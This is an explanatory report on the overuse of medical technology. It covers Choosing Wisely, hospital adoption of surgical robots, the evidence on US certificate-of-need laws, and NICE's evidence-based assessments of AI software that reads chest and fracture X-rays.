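The Choosing Wisely campaign began in the United States in 2012 and has since spread to more than 30 countries. Its premise was that habit and fear lead to unnecessary tests, and that advice from respected colleagues might reduce them. Professional societies drew up lists of services that doctors and patients should question. Imaging appeared in 24 of the first 45 recommendations, and the American College of Physicians put scans for nonspecific back pain second on its list.

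The early results were poor. AJMC, a managed care journal, reported on insurance claims for seven of the listed services up to the third quarter of 2013. Imaging for back pain had not changed, and use of anti-inflammatory drugs by patients with certain chronic conditions, which the campaign advised against, had risen by 12.5 per cent. Two and a half years after the launch, low-value back imaging among commercially insured Americans had fallen by only 4 per cent in relative terms.

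Later figures are a little better. AAFP's *Can Choosing Wisely prevent acute low back pain from becoming chronic?* describes an analysis of 32 low-value services in Medicare. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of patients who received at least one of them fell from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent, and spending on them fell by about 11 per cent. These are national trends with no comparison group, so other changes in American medicine may explain part of the decline. Opioid prescriptions for back pain rose over the same years.

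Levinson and Leis (2022), in *Improving healthcare value*, offer a partial explanation. The societies' lists emphasised many "easy wins", which are not the largest sources of waste, and most unnecessary care is intertwined with appropriate care. A rule against scanning back pain is hard to apply to a frightened patient whose pain might be the rare serious kind. The campaign also did not change the machines, the fees or the lawsuits. Radiologists are the specialists best placed to refuse a pointless scan, but Levin remarked that they "don't want to alienate their referral sources". Koenig's blood bank doctor likewise seldom turned a colleague down.

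### Surgical robots

A surgeon controls a surgical robot from a console, steering instruments that reach the patient through small cuts. Surgeons adopted it especially for radical prostatectomy, the removal of a cancerous prostate. Surgeons in Germany used a robot in 3 per cent of these operations in 2008 and 46 per cent in 2018 (Kuklinski, Vogel and colleagues, 2023, *Robotic-assisted surgery for prostatectomy*).

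Hospitals that buy a robot then do more prostate operations. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* compares hospitals that bought one after 2016 with hospitals that never did. In 2016 the two groups were level, at 33.9 and 34.4 operations a year. By 2023 the buyers averaged 56.8 and the others 39.3. Subtracting one rise from the other leaves

(56.8 − 33.9) − (39.3 − 34.4) = 18.0

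extra operations a year at each hospital that bought a robot. The two groups had followed similar trends before the purchases, so the buyers were not simply hospitals that were already growing. *The institutional impact of robotic surgery adoption* reports a similar pattern in South Korea. Prostate operations jumped by about five a quarter when hospitals adopted the robot and then kept climbing by about one more each quarter.

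The Japanese hospitals without robots did not lose operations on average, so the buyers' growth did not clearly come at their expense. In England, by contrast, *Effect of patient choice and hospital competition on service configuration and technology adoption within cancer surgery* (Aggarwal, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) found that 37 of the 65 centres offering the operation in 2010 had a significant net loss of patients to other centres over the next four years. Ten of the 37 stopped offering the operation, but no centre with a robot did. By the end of 2014, 39 of the 55 remaining centres had a robot, up from 12 of the original 65.

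One of at least three possible explanations for these patterns is that hospitals want to recover a fixed cost. A hospital pays for a robot whether or not anyone uses it. If the robot costs $300,000 a year, each operation carries $3,000 of that cost at 100 operations a year and $1,000 at 300, so managers have a reason to fill the schedule. Similarly, a scanner that costs more than $2 million needs over 1,300 scans at $1,500 each to cover its price, before running costs. If this were the whole explanation, hospitals would use the robot for every operation it can do, but *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Marcus, Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, 2017) found that in English hospitals robots spread fairly quickly in prostate surgery, more slowly in partial kidney removal, and slowest in hysterectomy.

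If hospitals compete for patients, a hospital may instead buy a robot because a rival has bought one. Li, Gail and colleagues (2014), in *Are hospitals "keeping up with the Joneses"?*, tested this on 554 hospitals in seven American states between 2001 and 2008. Hospitals whose nearest neighbour already had a robot had about 1.7 times the odds of buying one, after adjusting for size, teaching status, location and number of operations. Neighbouring hospitals also serve similar patients and hear from the same sales staff, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the English closures suggest that a hospital's fear of being left without a robot could be well founded. Hofmann's handheld ultrasound case is similar, though robots cost much more.

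*Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) reports the first randomised trial of whether robotic prostate removal gives better results than open surgery. The trial assigned 326 men in Brisbane to one operation or the other. Men in the robotic group lost about a third as much blood and went home sooner, but their urinary and sexual function was no better at twelve weeks, and a follow-up found no difference at two years. One surgeon did the robotic operations and another the open ones, so the trial could not fully separate the effect of the robot from that of the surgeon. A shorter stay is a real benefit, but the promise of better function had done much to attract patients, and the trial did not support it.

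These explanations can all be true of one hospital. It may buy a robot because its neighbour did, look for patients to cover the cost, and still send men home a day or two earlier. Competition may even do some good if it moves operations to centres where surgeons do them more often, though that is not why hospitals buy robots.

### The four questions applied to scanners and robots

Scanners provide the clearest evidence that the extra use had little value, because doctors ordered most of the extra back scans in the weeks when guidelines advise waiting. The scanner evidence also comes closest to showing that use rose with availability while need stayed the same. Back pain is unlikely to differ much between areas with many and few machines, and Shreibati and Baker observed the same doctors before and after a purchase. The effect on scanning was small, and payment explains some of it. The back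 pain studies reveal little about whether hospitals adopt machines before there is evidence for them, since hospitals had good reasons to own an MRI machine before doctors used it for back pain.

Robots are the better example of adoption before evidence. Most English centres that removed prostates had one by 2014, two years before the Brisbane results. Robots also provide the best evidence of rivalry between hospitals, but they don't show whether need changed. The number of men diagnosed with prostate cancer is not a reliable measure of need, because it rises when doctors test more men, and some of the cancers they find would never have caused trouble. Operating on one of those men adds to the hospital's volume but does him no good, whether or not the surgeon uses a robot.

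## Certificate-of-need laws: making hospitals prove need before they buy

Hospitals could buy surgical robots without showing that patients needed them, but most American states require proof of need for some purchases. Under a certificate-of-need law, a health-care provider must show a state agency that the community needs a new facility, service or machine before opening or buying it. States have had these laws since the 1960s, which makes them the longest trial of formal need review.

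### From federal pressure to state choice

New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964 to restrict new hospital buildings. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*, report that hospital expenses grew by 6 to 9 per cent a year between 1965 and 1978. The Cicero Institute, which campaigns for repeal, accepts in its *2025 Playbook for Certificate of Need Repeal* (2025) that the original worry was genuine. Medicare covered whatever a hospital spent and paid a margin on top, so a hospital ran little risk in building too much.

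In 1972 Congress made payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, conditional on reviews of large capital projects. In 1974 it passed the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act, which threatened to withhold federal money from states that had no certificate-of-need programme. Within four years only three states lacked one. According to Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, legislators hoped the laws would prevent duplicate facilities, concentrate difficult operations in hospitals that did many of them, and stop new clinics from taking the paying patients while older hospitals treated everyone else.

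The cost argument weakened in 1983, when Medicare began paying a flat amount for each diagnosis and hospitals could no longer pass on the cost of spare capacity. Congress repealed the 1974 act in 1986, and eleven states had dropped their programmes by 1990, though some later brought them back.

Certificate-of-need laws remain in force in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to Becker's ASC Review's *5 updates on certificate of need* and HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026). Counts of 38 include states such as Wisconsin, which has no formal programme but restricts some kinds of expansion. The count is a poor guide to how much each state regulates. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Certificate of Need Reform* notes that Maine and West Virginia cover more than a dozen categories of care, while Indiana and Ohio cover only long-term care.

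The federal government now presses states to loosen certificate-of-need laws. The Trump administration bases each state's share of a $50 billion rural health fund partly on whether it does so. HFMA counted 17 states that had promised changes to get the money, though CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* (2026) reported only six that planned to revisit theirs. In April 2026 Tennessee voted to end review of most general hospitals from 2030.

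### What an applicant has to prove

In Connecticut, a provider seeking a certificate of need first places a notice in a local newspaper describing the project and its cost. At least 20 days later, it files an application with a $500 fee. State staff have 30 days to decide whether the application is complete. If they ask for more information, the applicant has 60 days to supply it, and the staff then have another 30 days to review it. This process can repeat several times.

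Once the file is complete, the staff have 90 days to review it. They must hold a public hearing if three people ask for one in writing, or if one person asks on behalf of an organisation with at least five people, so a rival hospital can easily force one. The state then has 60 days from the close of the hearing record to decide.

States differ most in how they define need, which Michigan calculates with a formula. *A methodology for projecting hospital bed need* describes a state commission that limits each hospital's beds so that they meet, but do not exceed, the demand for care in the area. Planners group zip codes and hospitals according to where people go for treatment, estimate each area's "bed need", and judge applications against the estimate. The estimate is harder to dispute than an opinion, but it measures expected demand rather than medical need. If planners base it on past use,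 an area where doctors fill spare beds with mild cases will appear to need a lot of beds, and the formula will lead planners to approve an expansion they should question.

Iowa's written rules require officials to consider 18 criteria. Officials may approve a new service only if they also find in writing that no cheaper, more efficient or more suitable alternative is available and that existing facilities of the same kind are used appropriately and efficiently. They must also find that patients would have serious problems getting care without the project and, for a new building, that the applicant has tried modernising or sharing an existing one as far as practicable. On paper, this comes close to a test of need in the strict sense, because officials must compare the project with the alternatives.

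In *Certificate of Need Process* (2025), Iowa's health department criticises how the state's own tests work in practice. The law does not define "efficient" or "serious problems". In 2002 the state refused an orthopaedic surgery centre partly because operating rooms at existing hospitals were running well below capacity. The department objects that underused operating rooms do not show that a hospital is badly run, and that turning newcomers away on these grounds rewards hospitals for leaving rooms empty. The test of serious problems can miss the patients with the worst problems, who may have stopped seeking care and so do not appear in treatment records.

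Iowa's reviewers also relied almost entirely on figures from applicants and their opponents. The department estimates that a rigorous review would take a team of specialists 8 to 12 weeks per application, and that its present resources would allow two or three such reviews a year. It receives about 13 applications a year, and the fees bring in roughly $105,000 annually.

Between 2000 and 2024 Iowa approved 291 of the 333 applications it decided. It approved 96 per cent of those for imaging and other equipment and every replacement or relocation, but only 46 per cent of those for long-term care. The department infers that review achieves little where approval is almost certain. That may be right, but a hospital that expects a refusal may never apply, so the approval rate could be high either because the law stops nothing or because it discourages weak projects before anyone files them. To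 find out which, researchers have to compare the care patients receive with and without the law.

### Scans on either side of a state line

Horwitz and colleagues studied MRI and CT scans by comparing Medicare patients on either side of borders between states that regulated scanner purchases and states that did not. Their 20 per cent sample of Medicare patients from 2009 to 2014 included about 2.4 million people living within 50 miles of such a border. Comparing whole states would have been misleading, because states with high medical spending are probably more likely to pass these laws. People who live a few miles apart on either side of a state line should be much alike, except that on one side a clinic needs permission to buy a scanner.

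The method, a regression discontinuity, fits one straight line to the scanning rates on each side of the border and measures the gap where the two lines meet it:

scanning rate = a + b₁R + b₂d + b₃Rd

Here R is 1 in the regulated state and 0 in the other, and d is the distance from the border. The coefficients b₂ and b₃ let the rate change with distance, and differently on each side. At the border d is zero, so b₁ is the jump in the rate that Horwitz and colleagues attribute to the law. Their main estimates of scanning cover people within 20 miles of the border on either side and give more weight to those closer to it. Half of the people in those estimates lived within six miles of the border.

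The method assumes that nothing else that affects scanning changes abruptly at the border. Horwitz and colleagues compared the populations on the two sides and found no significant jump. They also asked regulators in every state whether its certificate-of-need law was really in force. California, for instance, has a statute that appears to require certificates but no working programme.

| Outcome | Regulated side compared with unregulated side |
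|---|---|
| Any MRI scan in a year | about 2% lower |
| Any CT scan in a year | no change |
| Seven kinds of low-value scan | 20–26% lower |
| High-value MRI | no change |
| High-value CT | about 6% lower |
| Chance that a neighbourhood has an MRI provider | about 14% lower |
| Chance that a neighbourhood has a CT provider | no change |

The low-value scans include MRI for nonspecific back pain and CT for headache, fainting or heel pain, when guidelines advise against them. Scans after an injury are the proxy for high-value imaging. MRI use fell by only 0.3 percentage points overall, but the fall in low-value scans was large. This pattern would be expected if extra machines mostly produce marginal scans that do patients little good. The Choosing Wisely campaign's advice achieved much less. Horwitz and colleagues calculate that if the border effect held for all of Medicare, there would be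 about 100,000 fewer back scans a year, saving $30 million to $300 million.

The evidence for back pain is the most convincing, because both the machines and the scans were scarcer on the regulated side. The CT results are harder to explain. Six of the seven low-value scans are CT scans, yet CT providers were just as common on the regulated side. Horwitz and colleagues had expected the law to affect CT less, since many CT scanners cost too little to need a certificate. Regulated providers may have owned fewer machines each, which the location data would not show. Or doctors there may have ordered fewer scans for some other reason, in which case the law did not cause the difference.

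Courtemanche and Garuccio raise the related problem that other state policies also change at the border. Horwitz and colleagues could not check this by comparing scanning before and after a change in the law, because no state in their data changed its law during the study period.

Low-value scanning also rose with distance into the regulated states. Twenty miles in, it was higher than at the border on the unregulated side. Horwitz and colleagues attribute this to regulated states using more medical care overall, so the law may still have kept scanning lower than it would otherwise have been. But firms place scanners just outside regulated states, and there are many more in northern Indiana and Ohio than across the line in Michigan. If these scanners raise use on the unregulated side, the gap at the border exaggerates the effect a law would have elsewhere. Patients who cross the border for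 a scan, however, make the gap look smaller.

### Why other research finds against the laws

Most of the literature is less favourable to the laws. The economist Matthew Mitchell reviewed 128 studies containing more than 450 statistical tests. In *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare*, Mitchell (2025) concludes that the laws raise spending, reduce access to care, undermine quality and fail underserved people. He has told Kentucky legislators that unfavourable test results outnumber favourable ones by more than four to one.

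That ratio seems to leave out the tests that found no effect. Iowa HHS reports that 51 per cent of Mitchell's results favour repeal and 36 per cent show no effect, which leaves about 13 per cent favouring the laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio observe that, on these numbers, repeal is almost as likely not to improve matters as to improve them. Iowa HHS calls this misleading, because a small study can miss a real effect. Iowa HHS is right that a null result is weak evidence that repeal does nothing, but it isn't evidence that repeal helps.

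Courtemanche and Garuccio give more weight to studies that can separate cause from coincidence, such as those that track a state before and after it repeals its law. They find fairly strong evidence that the laws reduce the number of competing facilities and increase the number of operations at each hospital. For operations done only in hospitals, nearly all the studies find worse or mixed quality under the laws. Of 17 studies of hospital efficiency, ten find that the laws raise the cost of producing care, and only one finds that they lower it. Evidence on prices, total spending and hospital profits is mixed. But for services that clinics can also provide, five of seven studies find better quality under the laws, possibly because officials screen out unsafe new providers.

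Differences between services explain part of the disagreement. David Cutler, a Harvard economist and co-author of the border study, also studied heart bypass surgery in Pennsylvania, which ended its certificate-of-need programme in 1996. After repeal, more hospitals offered the operation, and patients moved towards surgeons with lower death rates. According to Iowa HHS, the study found that these gains roughly offset the cost of the new surgical units. The same law can therefore do harm by limiting new heart programmes, which can give patients better surgeons, and good by limiting extra scanners, which mostly lead to unneeded images for patients with back pain.

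Studies also measure different outcomes. Fewer scanners in a regulated state could mean reduced access or successful restraint, and counting machines does not show which. Horwitz and colleagues could distinguish the two because they knew why each patient had the scan. Total spending is a broader measure. EconoTimes' *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending* (2026) describes an estimate that repeal reduced health spending by 7.6 per cent relative to the size of a state's economy. This could be true even if the laws also prevent useless scans, because those scans cost little compared with everything else hospitals spend money on.

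Certificate-of-need laws cover different services in different states, but many researchers record only whether a state has one, so Indiana, which reviews only long-term care, can count as regulated in a study of surgery. The laws also apply only to new spending, and existing providers keep what they already own. A new law will therefore have little effect at first, and a study that ends after two years may miss most of its impact.

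Many of the people who write about these laws also campaign or have an interest in the outcome. Mitchell recommended reforms including outright repeal to a Missouri legislative committee in 2022 and co-wrote a brief for reform for the Pacific Legal Foundation, whose lawyers work with legislators to end the laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the laws in August 2026 after an analysis of almost 130 studies (Parduhn, 2026, *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws*). That analysis presumably covered much the same literature that Mitchell reviewed, so the two conclusions shouldn't count as independent.

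On the other side, the Kentucky Hospital Association paid for Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, though Courtemanche and Garuccio say the views are their own. They are sympathetic to the hospitals' argument that the laws protect struggling hospitals, but their findings on quality and efficiency do little to help the hospitals' case. NCHA's *Image vs Reality* (2016), which North Carolina's hospital association hosts, dismisses research on scanning by the Mercatus Center, Mitchell's former employer, as a "thinly veiled ideological attack". A grant from the National Institute on Aging supported the border study.

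### When rivals judge the need

The most serious objection to the laws is that existing hospitals can use them to keep competitors out. Economists call it capture when a regulator ends up serving the businesses it is supposed to regulate. Capture is a particular danger here because the people who know most about whether a town needs another clinic often run the clinics it already has.

Courtemanche and Garuccio consider 38 states, only six of which bar outsiders from intervening in an application. They cite a study of 262 Kentucky applications from 2019 to 2023, in which the state refused 16 per cent of those that went through full review when nobody objected and 57 per cent when somebody did. Opposed applications also took almost twice as long, 10.2 months against 5.4. Existing providers had an easier route, since more than 60 per cent of their applications qualified for a simplified review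 in which competitors could not object and the applicant did not have to show need. In West Virginia the state refused only 4 per cent of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17 per cent because competitors opposed them.

Opposition can pay even when it fails. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2023), another group that campaigns against the laws, describes a competitor's challenge that delayed a Tennessee hospital by four years although the hospital won. Iowa HHS sets out the incentive as a formula. If a new clinic would cost an existing hospital an amount A, and opposition lowers the chance of approval from p₁ to p₂, the hospital gains from opposing as long as it spends less than

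(p₁ − p₂) × A.

In Iowa's certificate-of-need records, opposed applications were 32 percentage points less likely to be approved, after adjusting for cost, type of service, purpose and date. A hospital that stood to lose $10 million to a new clinic could therefore rationally spend up to $3.2 million opposing it, and that money would not go to patient care.

These figures do not prove that objections cause refusals, because hospitals choose which applications to fight and may choose weak ones or those in areas that already have plenty of capacity. Need review exists to hear objections based on existing capacity. But hospitals have the same incentive to object whether or not the town needs the clinic, so an official learns from an objection mainly that the newcomer would take business away. The ophthalmologist Jay Singleton has argued in court that North Carolina's law creates monopolies for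 existing providers. A trial court rejected his challenge in December 2025, and the case is now on appeal.

Hospitals reply that their income from profitable operations pays for emergency care and for patients who cannot pay. An adviser to Hawaii's governor made this argument in 2026 against exempting surgery centres from review. States also use approval to get commitments from hospitals. *Repeal or Retool* (Pitsor and Parham) describes an Illinois hospital that asked permission to close and had to keep some services running in a poor community. These may be good policies, but they make the review about whether an existing hospital needs the money rather than whether patients need a new clinic. When Tennessee's review of general hospitals ends, the state will instead use licences to require hospitals to treat Medicaid patients and provide charity care. Not all hospital companies want the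 protection. Sam Hazen, the head of HCA Healthcare, told Congress in April 2026 that the laws now limit competition and raise prices.

Better design can limit capture. A state can take away rivals' power to force a hearing while still accepting their data, and it can check forecasts against insurance claims that neither side controls. It can also make failed objections expensive, as Mississippi's 2026 reform does by requiring anyone who appeals an approval to pay a successful applicant's reasonable legal fees. Iowa HHS recommends tracking what approved projects actually cost and dropping the test of whether existing facilities are used efficiently. It is still uncertain whether these changes would preserve the benefits of review, because few studies account for differences between state laws.

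The current reforms may not provide a good test, because several of them remove scanners from review. Delaware has stopped reviewing medical equipment that costs less than $5.8 million, and Horwitz and colleagues put the price of a new MRI machine at between $1 million and $3 million. Cavanaugh (2026) reports in *CON Quarterly* that direct competitors in Rhode Island can no longer oppose an application, which is the change that critics of capture most wanted. The same reform ended the review of imaging equipment, where the evidence that need review prevents useless care is strongest.

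## NICE and AI that reads chest X-rays: evidence before adoption

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether a technology benefits patients enough to justify its cost. Its advice covers patients wherever they live, whereas state officials who run certificate-of-need programmes consider whether a particular area needs another machine. NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, recalls in Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) that it set out 26 years earlier to end the "postcode lottery" in access to medicines.

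In September 2023 NICE ruled on artificial intelligence (AI) software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. It decided that the NHS should use the software only in research, because nobody had shown that it helped the patients concerned. Some hospitals were already using it, and the government has since paid for many more to do so.

### How an assessment runs

NICE staff begin an assessment by writing a scope, in which they fix the patients, the comparator and the outcomes before anyone looks at results. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose a flattering comparison. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), the patients are adults whose general practitioner (GP) sent them for an X-ray. The comparator is a radiologist, or a radiographer trained to write reports, reading the X-ray without the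 software. The outcomes include accuracy, the wait for a CT scan and a diagnosis, and the number of people who have a CT scan.

An independent academic group then searches for studies that match the scope and, where the evidence allows, models the costs and health gains. A committee that includes doctors and lay members discusses the findings. NICE publishes a draft for comment before the committee makes its final decision.

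NICE counts health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length of life that a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a technology divided by the extra QALYs it produces, both measured against the comparator:

ICER = (cost of new − cost of old) ÷ (QALYs from new − QALYs from old)

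Suppose a patient would live four years at a quality of 0.6 on the current treatment, which is 2.4 QALYs, and five years at 0.7 on a new one, which is 3.5. If the new treatment costs £45,000 and the current one £12,000, the ICER is £33,000 ÷ 1.1, or £30,000 per QALY.

Since April 2026 NICE's standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026), up from £20,000 to £30,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine below the old range could expect a recommendation, and one above it did not count as cost-effective. For a medicine within the range, the committee also weighed factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was. The treatment in the example would have been at the top of the old range and is now in the middle of the new one. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

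The threshold is meant to represent the health the NHS could gain by spending the same money on other patients. At £25,000 per QALY, £33,000 would buy 1.32 QALYs elsewhere, so spending it on a treatment that adds 1.1 QALYs causes a net loss of 0.22 across all patients. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would buy only 0.94 QALYs elsewhere, so the treatment produces a net gain of 0.16. Assessors call this difference the net health benefit.

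### Fourteen products and no study that fitted

The chest X-ray software went through a faster route called early value assessment, which NICE uses for promising technologies that might meet a national need. The committee decides whether patients should have early access while researchers gather more evidence, not whether to adopt the technology permanently.

GPs could wait a long time for X-ray reports because hospitals had a backlog and too few people to read the images. In some areas, lung specialists would not accept a patient for CT until the report was ready. In 2018, doctors diagnosed more than 65 per cent of lung cancers at stage 3 or 4, the most advanced stages. The software might help by marking suspicious areas on the image or moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

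In *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images*, Colquitt, Jordan and colleagues (2024) found no studies that compared a specialist using the software with a specialist working alone on X-rays requested by GPs. They summarised the six closest studies, and an addendum covered five more that compared the software alone with a specialist. NICE had no evidence for 10 of the 14 products.

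All eleven studies used past X-rays. Some excluded poor-quality images or the smallest nodules, which are hard to read. Only one study clearly used patients referred by GPs. This matters because GPs mostly order chest X-rays to rule cancer out, while hospital patients are more likely to have cancer, and at a stage when it is easy to see.

No study had measured the time to a CT referral or the time to a diagnosis, although the software was supposed to shorten both. Two studies had measured how long specialists took to read an X-ray, and neither found that the software made them faster.

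The committee also worried that if the software marked healthy lungs as suspicious and specialists accepted the result, more people without cancer would have CT scans, with the anxiety and expense that follow. Colquitt and colleagues add that the scans would expose people to more radiation and that the software might reveal harmless nodules. The extra demand could also overburden CT departments and delay scans for patients who did have cancer. The software could therefore start the kind of cascade that followed unnecessary back scans.

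The committee could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, and it limited the software to research. Hospitals had to pay for it with company, research or "non-core" NHS funding. Hospitals already using it could continue only under a proper evaluation and with a clinician reviewing every X-ray. In its draft, NICE had stated more bluntly that the software "cannot be used for early routine use" while researchers gathered evidence. The cost threshold played no part in the decision. Colquitt and colleagues could only outline an economic model and list the missing numbers.

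### Why fracture software got two years

In January 2025 NICE reached a different decision about software that looks for broken bones. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) lets urgent care centres use four products for two years while the companies collect evidence. The companies must confirm that they have agreements to collect it and must show NICE every year that the work is on track. NICE may withdraw the guidance if they don't, and it will review the evidence after the two years before deciding on routine use.

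The reviewers found 16 studies. In one, emergency doctors spotted 61 per cent of fractures unaided and 74 per cent with a product called BoneView. In another, the figure rose from 74 to 83 per cent with a different product, RBfracture. None of the key studies found that the software led clinicians to raise more false alarms.

This evidence had some of the same weaknesses as the chest X-ray studies. Most of the studies used old images, and none took place in British urgent care. The unaided doctors also did worse than clinical experts would expect in practice, which may have exaggerated the software's benefit. But the studies compared clinicians with and without the software, which was the comparison NICE had asked for.

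A mistake by the fracture software was also easier to correct. In urgent care, a doctor or nurse reads the X-ray first, and a radiologist or reporting radiographer writes the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later. The fracture software helps the first reader, so a specialist can still catch a fracture that the reader and the software both missed. The chest X-ray software helps the specialist who writes the report, and a GP who receives a normal report has less reason to send the patient for a CT scan.

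The software's cost-effectiveness was uncertain. Some companies gave no price, so the assessors assumed £1 per scan, and experts estimated setup costs at between £1,200 and £120,000. Three of the four products had a positive net health benefit in the model, but most of the confidence intervals included zero. The committee concluded that the software could plausibly be cost-effective, which is a lower standard than showing that it is. That seems a reasonable standard for a two-year trial period when the tool is cheap and backed by a second reader.

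NICE limited a fifth fracture product, qMSK, to research because the reviewers found no study comparing clinicians with and without it. qMSK already had a European safety mark as a class 2b medical device, a higher-risk class than 2a, which covered the four products NICE allowed. All 14 chest X-ray products were also classified as medical devices. A company selling a medical device must show that it is acceptably safe and performs as described. Software can meet that standard by marking nodules reliably, even if radiologists would have seen the same nodules without it or patients wait just as long for treatment. The safety regulator also has no reason to ask whether the NHS could do more good with the money.

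### From accurate software to earlier diagnosis

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how hospitals in Greater Manchester ran one AI product without letting it affect care, and adjusted which of its findings counted as urgent. The best version had a sensitivity of 95.87 per cent and an estimated specificity of 79.11 per cent.

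These sound like good figures, but few people whom GPs send for a chest X-ray have lung cancer. In a trial covering five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, doctors diagnosed it after about 0.6 per cent of the X-rays, as Woznitza, Smith and colleagues found in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). For 10,000 X-rays, the Manchester figures would then give roughly these results:

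| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| No lung cancer | 2,076 | 7,864 | 9,940 |

Only about one flagged X-ray in 37 comes from a person with lung cancer. Even this figure is too high, because the Manchester team measured sensitivity on patients whose cancer was visible on the X-ray, and X-rays miss about one cancer in five. The paper also reports that 99.95 per cent of the X-rays the software did not flag were free of cancer, but calling every X-ray normal would be right 99.4 per cent of the time.

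A specialist reads each flagged X-ray before anyone is sent for a CT scan, so the effect on patients depends on what specialists do with the 2,076 false alarms. Dismissing them all would add no scans, but sending one in ten for CT would add about 46,000 a year across the roughly 2.2 million chest X-rays that English GPs request. A study of the software's accuracy cannot show how specialists will respond, and NICE found that evidence on this was missing.

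The LungIMPACT trial, by Woznitza and colleagues, tested whether the software speeds up care. NICE had named the trial in 2023 as a possible source of useful evidence. It covered 93,326 X-rays between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspicious images so that they could read them first. On the other days, staff worked through the queue as usual. Specialists could see the software's marks on both kinds of day, so the trial compared two ways of using AI and had no comparison days without it.

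Reports came back faster on the alert days, with the median wait falling from 47 hours to 34. But among patients who had a CT scan, the median wait for it was 53 days in both groups. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. With only 558 cancers, the trial could not rule out an improvement of up to about 17 per cent in the time to diagnosis. The result for CT scans was much more precise, and any benefit there was probably small.

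Woznitza said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Under the national standard, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 172 CT scans in the trial took place on the same day.

The software and the specialist's report disagreed about at least one finding on 30 per cent of the X-rays. Expert reviewers checked 26,505 of these and judged that 21,511 (81 per cent) needed no action. The trial's published summary gives a higher share of actionable cases, apparently because it counts 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. Specialists told the researchers that they dismissed most false alarms quickly.

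### Arguments against waiting

The most troubling objection to a research-only ruling is that people may die while researchers collect data. Fewer than one in ten lung cancer patients survive for five years, and early diagnosis may improve their chances. LungIMPACT seems at first to support the objection. For 53 people with cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the specialist reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the specialist marked the X-ray as abnormal.

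But these 53 patients waited even though their hospitals had the software and the specialists could see its marks. A mark may also have had nothing to do with the tumour, since the software looks for 29 kinds of abnormality, including an enlarged heart. The cases are a good reason to study how specialists should respond when the software disagrees with them, but weaker evidence that buying it would have saved anyone.

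There was also a promising alternative without AI. In an earlier trial, some of the same researchers had radiographers report X-rays immediately and send suspicious cases for a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Reviewers who ask whether a simpler option would be enough should still compare the software with this service as well as with the existing queue.

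Outside chest X-rays, NICE has recommended five AI products that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that this guidance was still a draft in December 2026.

Developers complain, with some reason, that their software changes faster than reviewers can assess it. In the fracture assessment, Rayvolve did badly in the economic model because one study found it had low specificity. Its maker, AZmed, objected that the study had used an outdated version, and the committee accepted the product after looking at a second study with better results. The chest X-ray review is a more striking example, because only two studies had measured how well any of the products detected lung cancer itself, and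 both tested Red dot, which was no longer on sale in Britain by February 2025.

A partial remedy would be a standard image test that every new version must pass, which would quickly settle questions of accuracy. Clinical experts suggested this to the chest X-ray committee, comparing it to the minimum standard that junior doctors must reach before they may report X-rays. Some findings also apply to later versions. LungIMPACT's patients waited for CT appointments, and a better algorithm would not create more appointments.

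The charge that thresholds are arbitrary has become stronger since the government decided to raise them. This was the first rise in 20 years, according to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE says the new range aims to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy, which is a different aim from getting the most health out of the NHS budget. In *Changes to NICE regulations*, the government described its plan to let ministers set the core threshold. Committees can also choose the acceptable figure within the range, as Bean, Monteil and Hewitt explain in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*.

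The exact number is debatable, but a limited budget makes some cut-off unavoidable. Without a stated cut-off, managers will still fund some treatments and refuse others, and patients will find it harder to see why. The threshold also affects fewer decisions than people might expect from the debate over it. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated and expected the higher range to add only three to five a year.

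### Hospitals that bought first

Three months before the chest X-ray ruling, the government announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund, partly to pay for software that reads chest X-rays. The maker of one such product announced in *Transformational AI diagnostic tool made available to radiologists* that six groups of hospitals had chosen it under the fund. Those groups performed 2.8 million chest X-rays a year, more than a third of England's total.

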